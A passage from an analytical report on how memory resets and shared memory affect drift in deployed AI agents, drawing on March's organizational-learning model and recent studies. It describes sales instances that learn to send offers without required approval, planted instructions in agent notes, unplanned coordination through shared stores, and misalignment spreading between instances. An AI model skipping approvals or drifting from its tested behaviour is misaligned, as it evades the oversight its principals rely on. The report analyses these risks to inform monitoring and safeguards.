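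He also expected the advantage to be decisive. If operators can copy workers freely, they will keep adding copies until wages barely cover the cost of the computers. A group of emulations that was only slightly more productive could then outbid the others for computing power, and emulations that refused to be replaced could not afford to keep running. A country that banned the practice might fall behind economically and militarily and drop the ban.

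A language model's performance can decline over a long run, even though the model doesn't get tired. Two examples from earlier in this report are the programming agent that needed a restart every hour and GPT-5.5, which did worse on puzzles with a memory that had been revised for a long time than with no memory. In cases like these, a company that resets its agents does better work than one that doesn't, so the payoff example doesn't apply.

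Forgetting can also reduce computing costs. Suppose an agent adds 500 tokens (a few hundred words) to its context at every step and has to read the whole context each time. Over 200 steps it reads about 10 million tokens. If it starts again with an empty context every 20 steps, it reads about 1 million. Providers usually charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, which narrows the difference in cost, and the agent may have to relearn something after each restart. A memory store also avoids most of the cost because the agent retrieves only the entries it needs, so cost is a good reason to clear the context often but a weak reason to delete the store.

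Security gives companies a stronger reason to delete stored memories. If an outsider has planted instructions in an agent's notes, wiping the notes removes the instructions even if nobody has noticed them. A thief can also steal more from an agent that keeps three months of customer correspondence than from one that keeps a day's.

Some users want models to forget. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) quotes Willison, who experiments a lot with these models and didn't want a fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to influence answers about work. OpenAI's temporary chats meet this demand, and a company could sell the same feature to businesses as a way to keep each client's information separate.

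Shulman's argument also gives reason for concern, because competition favours restarting from the most productive state, which may not be the one testers would choose. Suppose the company has two saved versions of its sales instance. One waits for approval before sending offers and closes 50 deals a month, and the other sends them without waiting and closes 55. A company under pressure will copy the second, and every reset will then restore the habit of skipping approval. Shulman warned that if a change to the emulations raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force everyone to adopt it. Companies may therefore keep using resets but drop the testing that made them a safeguard.

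### Open models and agents kept inside the company

Pressure could also come from models that anyone can download and modify. Some researchers who study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, predict that once the technique is widespread, somebody will release open agents with no limit on how far they can change from the state in which they were tested. If those agents are much more capable than agents with such limits, developers of closed models who would otherwise have kept to safer designs might feel pushed to release similar agents.

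The same researchers still think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the general public the riskiest kind, with updates that are both unbounded and unreadable. One reason is that companies can see the danger. Another is that agents with readable notes may be good enough for most office work, so companies would gain little from selling the riskiest kind to the mass market. The riskiest kind would be most useful for problems such as cancer research or difficult mathematics, which a company could work on internally or with a few trusted partners.

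In that case, the company would periodically test a snapshot of its internal agent and release it to customers to replace the previous one. Customers would get something close to Shulman's resets, since each new version would start from a tested state. But the prediction assumes that open developers apply little pressure and that regulators don't object to a large gap between what companies use themselves and what they sell. The researchers are unsure how likely this outcome is.

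Keeping such agents internal would protect the public from some misuse, but Mallen worries most about an agent inside an AI company acquiring aims of its own, and that danger would remain. The company also has the strongest reason to preserve these agents' memory, because a few weeks' lead in research could be worth more to it than customer satisfaction.

### What safety reports and laws ask for

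Companies could resist this pressure by committing to limits on memory in their risk reports. Redwood Research examined several of these reports in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during a deployment. Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 did not, although OpenAI's contained useful evidence about monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but did not discuss such spread as a possible cause.

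Even in Anthropic's report, the sections that assess overall risk leave out this discussion. Redwood Research recommends that Anthropic list the spread of misalignment between instances as a separate risk and assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout a deployment, instead of assuming they do. A company that followed this advice would have to explain how memory affects its agents over time, but it wouldn't have to limit that memory. Redwood Research doesn't describe any of the companies as having promised such limits.

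Privacy law comes closer to requiring a limit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organizations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose. That covers much of what the sales instance stores about customers, and even its note that the sales director sends approval forms late, which is about an identifiable person. But the company can argue that it still needs the delivery addresses of its current customers. And if the instance has turned the note into a general rule that approval can follow the offer, the rule names nobody, so the law could require the company to delete the note without requiring it to correct the bad habit.

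A safety law could go further by setting a maximum time between tests of an agent's behavior, or between resets, whatever its memory contains. It is unclear whether any law in force in December 2026 does this.

### Which resets would last

Resets are most likely to last when they make agents cheaper to run or better at their work. A company has good reason to start each invoice check with an empty context, and to restart a programming agent that keeps repeating the same steps. It will also wipe an instance after a security breach, because the harm is obvious and the wipe happens only once.

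Most of these resets clear the context but keep the memory store. The programming agent that restarted every hour, for example, saved its notes for the next session before each restart. Competition therefore does least to protect the resets that matter most for slow drift, those that delete the notes in which an instance has recorded its habits.

Using fresh instances as auditors or for important decisions could also survive competition. A company needs only a few of them, and customers lose nothing because the working instances keep their memories. Restarting from a snapshot that already contains most of the knowledge a job requires is also affordable, but the company would be tempted to skip testing the snapshot, because an untested one does the next day's work just as well.

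Resets look least likely to last where they regularly delete what a personal assistant or a sales instance has learned about its customers. Customers would notice the loss every month but rarely the benefit. These resets would probably survive only where a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insisted on them.

A reset requirement would at least be easier to enforce than a penalty for drift, because inspectors wouldn't have to wait for an incident. They could look up the date of the oldest entry in an instance's memory store. They would also have to check that nobody had copied the old notes into a shared folder before the wipe and given the new instance access to them.

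## Whether shared memory moves divergence to the organization

Suppose all forty sales instances use one memory, and an entry in it comes to read "approval can follow the offer". All forty now behave alike, but they send offers before getting approval. The main objection to shared memory is that it can keep instances alike while the whole group departs from what its *principals*, the people it works for, intended. A second company that runs the same model with its own shared memory may depart in a different direction, so the two companies' copies diverge from each other.

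### How far a pooled memory strays

This example, with invented numbers, shows when the charge is right. It has 100 instances working for 100 steps, on the scale from the reset calculation, where the tested state is 0. At each step, every instance moves by its own random amount, with variance 1. All the instances also move together by a random amount with variance 0.25, perhaps because they deal with the same sales director. These movements are independent and have mean zero.

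If the instances keep separate memories, the difference between any two has variance 2 × 1 × 100 = 200, or a standard deviation of 14.1. The common movements cancel out.

If the system averages all the memories at every step, the difference disappears and most of the individual movements cancel. The variance of the shared memory's distance from the tested state is

$$100\left(\frac{1}{100} + 0.25\right) = 26,$$

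which gives a standard deviation of 5.1. The average of 100 separate instances would have strayed just as far, so pooling has not caused this shift. More instances would hardly reduce it, because the common movements alone produce a standard deviation of 5.0.

If the system instead adopts one instance's record at each step, it keeps all of that instance's random movement. The variance is then 100 × 1.25 = 125, the standard deviation is 11.2, and every instance inherits the result.

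| Arrangement | Typical difference between two instances | Typical distance of one instance from the tested state | Typical distance of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | 14.1 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Average of all memories | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| One instance's record adopted each time | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Sharing memory makes group shift worse only if the system lets single instances decide what every instance remembers. A rule that the last write wins comes close to this, because the group in effect adopts one record. Weighing evidence from many instances is closer to averaging their records, although no system can literally average sentences.

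The gap between two companies depends on where the common movements come from. If they come from each company's own managers and customers, two averaged memories typically end up 7.2 apart. If they come from the model itself, or from public text that both companies' instances read, they cancel out and the gap is only 1.4. Both companies have strayed by about 5 in nearly the same direction, so comparing them would reveal almost none of that drift. Some differences between companies are also appropriate, because their principals want different things.

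The calculation leaves out feedback. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent infers a faulty rule, follows it, and infers it again from the resulting records.

 

*KEEPER* (2026) similarly reports that wrong claims survive as a model keeps rewriting its memory. If every step also enlarged the existing deviation by 2 percent, the averaged memory would stray by 18.2 instead of 5.1, and separate memories would stray by 39.9 each. But this feedback may be stronger in a shared memory, because a hundred instances can act on the same entry and produce a hundred records that seem to confirm it.

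### Memory contagion and unplanned cooperation

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a bias can pass from one agent to another through stored work. One agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and a judge that favored long answers chose which to store. A second agent then answered questions after reading either these stored answers or answers chosen by an unbiased judge.

With an older DeepSeek chat model, the distance between the second agent's behavior in the two conditions was 13.18 (95 percent confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10) when the store kept the answers in full. The distance fell to 2.03 when a language model summarized the answers first, probably because summaries shorten long answers. The effect appeared even when only a fifth of the stored answers were biased. But the distance was 0.00 with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a preference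 for citing authorities did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs.

The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret. Liu defines the judges' scores as lying between 0 and 1 but reports distances above 13. The biased judge chose answers averaging 298 words, against 290 for the unbiased one, which is a very small bias to pass on. An effect of exactly zero is also surprising, since even an unbiased model would normally write slightly different answers after reading different records. The study shows that a habit of style can spread through a store, but it is a poor guide to how far priorities would spread among current models.

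Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, compared shared and private stores. Four agents each received an arithmetic task and a store that their instructions described as their own workspace. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and none was told that the others existed. With a shared store, both of the agents holding halves reached the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second version, which another researcher built independently. With private stores, they never did.

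When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Agents didn't always accept what they read. In one run, two agents saved different answers under the same name, and the agent whose answer had been overwritten recognized the replacement as wrong and submitted its own.

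A shared store can lead separate instances to act as a group, whether or not anyone planned it, as agents did in the July 2026 OpenAI test. An instance can still reject a shared error that it can check for itself, such as a wrong sum, but it has no similar way to check whether the company really objects to late approval forms.

### Whether sharing narrows the range of views

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals. They measured variety with a score that roughly counts distinct ideas, treating near-duplicates as one. Increasing a group from three agents to seven raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated somewhat higher for quality,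 however (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10).

Agents' ideas were more varied at the start when they wrote them down before seeing anyone else's. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept them criticizing one another for longer. These agents shared a discussion rather than a lasting memory, but with a shared memory, too, an instance reads the others' conclusions before it has formed its own. The company wants this for a refund rule, but it is a drawback when the company needs new ideas or an independent check.

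Labels that show how many agents reported a fact can add to the pressure to conform. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a group's notes and asked them to choose among three options. In the hardest version, every agent knew the misleading facts, but only one knew each useful fact. Removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. If forty sales instances record that the director sends forms late, a model may treat this as forty pieces of evidence that lateness is acceptable, even though all forty watched the same director.

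In these tests, keeping the rarest notes did no better on average than keeping notes at random, because a rare fact can also be misleading.

Apparent agreement can also hide disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that some agents that gave in to a unanimous majority still internally represented the premise of their original answer. An auditor who reads only the shared conclusion would miss this, so it is better to collect each instance's view before it sees the others'.

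Other results favor sharing. *Learning to Share* (2026) gave teams working in parallel on one task a shared memory, which reduced repeated work without lowering the quality of their solutions. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that closer connections between language-model agents in a search task raised earnings for agents that began from random starting points, but not for the default agents. This may be because sharing helps most when agents have different things to share.

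Sharing within groups can also make the groups diverge from each other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studied populations of agents that developed conventions by interacting. Longer memories left more rival conventions, and centralized networks settled sooner but ended up more fragmented. Two departments or companies could each firmly agree on different rules.

No one has yet run the direct test, which would give identical instances either shared or separate memories for months, then measure both the range of their views and their distance from the tested state. *MemBubble* (2026) measures how memory narrows the range of a model's responses, but it uses fixed histories, so it can't show how that range changes as instances keep writing to the memory.

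### March's model of organizational learning

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models a similar problem in human organizations. The model represents reality as 30 questions, each with a true answer of 1 or −1. Each of 50 individuals starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 about every question, where 0 means no opinion. The organization also has a *code*, the accepted beliefs contained in its rules, procedures and norms. The code starts at 0 on every question.

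In each period, individuals learn from the code. Where the code holds an opinion that differs from an individual's, the individual adopts it with probability $p_1$. The code also learns from individuals, but only from those who are right about more questions than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code on a question, the code changes with probability

$$1 - (1 - p_2)^k,$$

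where $p_2$ sets how fast the code learns and $k$ is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If $p_2$ is 0.5 and five of seven disagree, $k$ is 3 and the code changes with probability 87.5 percent.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code copies well-informed individuals and everyone else copies the code, including its mistakes. March ran each version 80 times, and with fixed membership the individuals and the code always ended up with identical beliefs. After that, nothing could correct the wrong ones.

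The organization ended up knowing less when individuals conformed quickly. If $p_1$, the chance of conforming in each period, is 0.9, someone who disagrees with an unchanging code has a 0.001 percent chance of still disagreeing after five periods. If $p_1$ is 0.1, the chance is 59 percent. An individual who is right where the code is wrong may therefore conform before the code can learn from them. The organization ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly from individuals who conformed slowly.

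A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed more of the new knowledge, while the fast learners gained more from it. Individuals therefore had little reason to learn slowly, even though the organization benefited when some did.

March then added turnover. In each period, every individual had a probability $p_3$ of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. Moderate turnover still improved the code when individuals conformed quickly, because some newcomers happened to be right where the code was wrong. When individuals conformed slowly, turnover made the code worse, because people left before the organization could use what they knew.

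Turnover mattered even more when reality changed. March gave each true answer a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then declined until it was no better than chance. With 10 percent turnover per period, its knowledge stayed at a moderate level. A code that stopped changing would decline even if all its answers were right at first. It would be right on 75 percent of the questions after 17 periods and 56.5 percent after 50, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

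Later models broadly support some turnover. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a low level of turnover improved learning and reduced the harm from fast conformity. In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006), individuals learn directly from one another and have knowledge that no one can write into the code. The results qualify some of March's conclusions.

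### Resets as turnover

A canonical memory plays the role of March's code. It overrides an instance's own records by definition, so it sets $p_1$ close to 1. March found that organizations learned least and gained most from turnover at that setting. Resetting an instance's private memory while keeping the shared one corresponds to replacing an individual. Turnover of 10 percent per period would mean resetting each instance once every 10 periods on average, with the resets staggered across instances. Wiping the shared memory would be more like founding the organization again.

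Unlike March's newcomers, who have varied beliefs, fresh instances of one model are nearly identical. If they read the shared memory before doing anything else, they resemble recruits chosen because they already agree with the code, and March expected such recruits to bring much less benefit. To gain from resets, a company could let a fresh instance work for a week with only the official rules and record its conclusions before it reads the shared memory. Using a different model for some of these instances would add variety.

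The code in March's model also learns only from individuals who know more than it does, whereas a company often can't tell which instances those are. A company that ranks sales instances by closed deals will copy the ones that skip approval. But real instances can observe some of reality for themselves. A customer's complaint about a wrong refund is evidence of a kind that no one in March's model receives, so errors probably become less firmly fixed in practice than in the model.

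*Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies March's warning to shared instructions for programming agents. It relies on three sources of new methods: agents reason for themselves when no instruction covers a task, they have more freedom when the risk is low, and teams add instructions based on their own experience. As the shared memory covers more tasks, agents have fewer occasions to reason for themselves.

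Companies may still have good economic reasons to centralize. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes local knowledge easier to record and lets headquarters process more of it. They add that local decisions may remain better during turbulence or innovation, which is also when March's organizations most needed newcomers.

### One visible error or a thousand hidden ones

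Supporters of shared memory reply that an error in shared memory is easier to find and reverse than many errors spread across separate memories. But a shared error also affects more instances, and whether easier correction makes up for this depends on how many of them would have made the error anyway.

Suppose one of 1,000 instances writes a harmful note. In a private store, the note affects only that instance, so it does 500 instance-days of harm if nobody finds it for 500 days. In a shared store, it affects all 1,000 instances and does the same harm in half a day. If a reviewer blocks 90 percent of harmful notes before they enter the shared store, the company can take 5 days to find the rest without increasing the average harm.

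If 200 instances would each have written the same note because they all deal with the same director, their private notes would do 100,000 instance-days of harm. Even without a reviewer, the company would have 100 days to find the shared version before it did as much harm. The defense is therefore strong for errors with a common cause but weak for one instance's unusual mistake.

Shared memory also reduces the number of test requests needed. In the earlier example, measuring one instance's rate of improper discounts precisely took about 2,000 requests, so measuring 100 instances with private memories would take about 200,000. If the instances share all their memory and have the same instructions, the company can measure the rate for all 100 by dividing about 2,000 requests among them.

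Once someone finds the error, they can trace it to its author, as Margalit and colleagues showed, and correct it for everyone. The correction does not recall offers already sent, and an instance that still has a private copy of the error may write it back to shared memory.

None of this helps if the reviewer doesn't recognize the error. In *The Memory Trap*, notes that looked narrow (level 2 or below) led to unsafe actions at a rate of 0.791, compared with 0.860 for the broadest notes. A reviewer who removed only general permissions would therefore miss many harmful entries. The danger varies by model, with rates from about 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 0.05 for Claude Fable 5. In a post for Redwood Research, Mallen suggests also tracking how often instances refer to an entry, which could reveal a spreading idea even if its wording looks harmless.

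Reviewers can compare the shared memory with a reference kept outside it. In the pooled-drift example, suppose checks against the original tested state remove 5 percent of the memory's deviation at every step. The memory's typical distance from that state then stays within 1.6, instead of reaching 5.1 after 100 steps and continuing to grow. But the reference has to stay fixed unless the principals deliberately change it. If the company approves the current memory as its new reference every 25 steps, reviewers will see a typical shift of only 2.5 at each check, while the total shift from the original state keeps growing.

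Auditors that don't read the shared memory can notice problems its users have come to accept, but the company has to keep the auditors separate in practice. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating and logging any storage that agents share, because even a temporary folder can become a channel between them. An auditor that uses the same folder as the sales instances may read their conclusions without anyone intending it.

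Several independent stores provide another check. If the 100 instances in the example are split among five averaged stores, 20 to each, every store typically strays by 5.5, barely more than the single store's 5.1. The benefit is much larger when each store adopts one instance's record at every step. Each store then typically strays by 11.2, but the average of all five strays by only 6.7, and any two typically differ by 14.1, which an auditor could notice. Different starting views also help a group escape an error. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups in which no agent began with the right answer improved more when their first answers were more varied.

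Separate stores help little when the same cause affects all of them. If the same director works with all five groups of sales instances, all five groups may come to record late approval as normal, and comparing their stores will reveal no disagreement. Someone has to compare the offers with finance's rule, and finance has to decide whether it still wants that rule followed.
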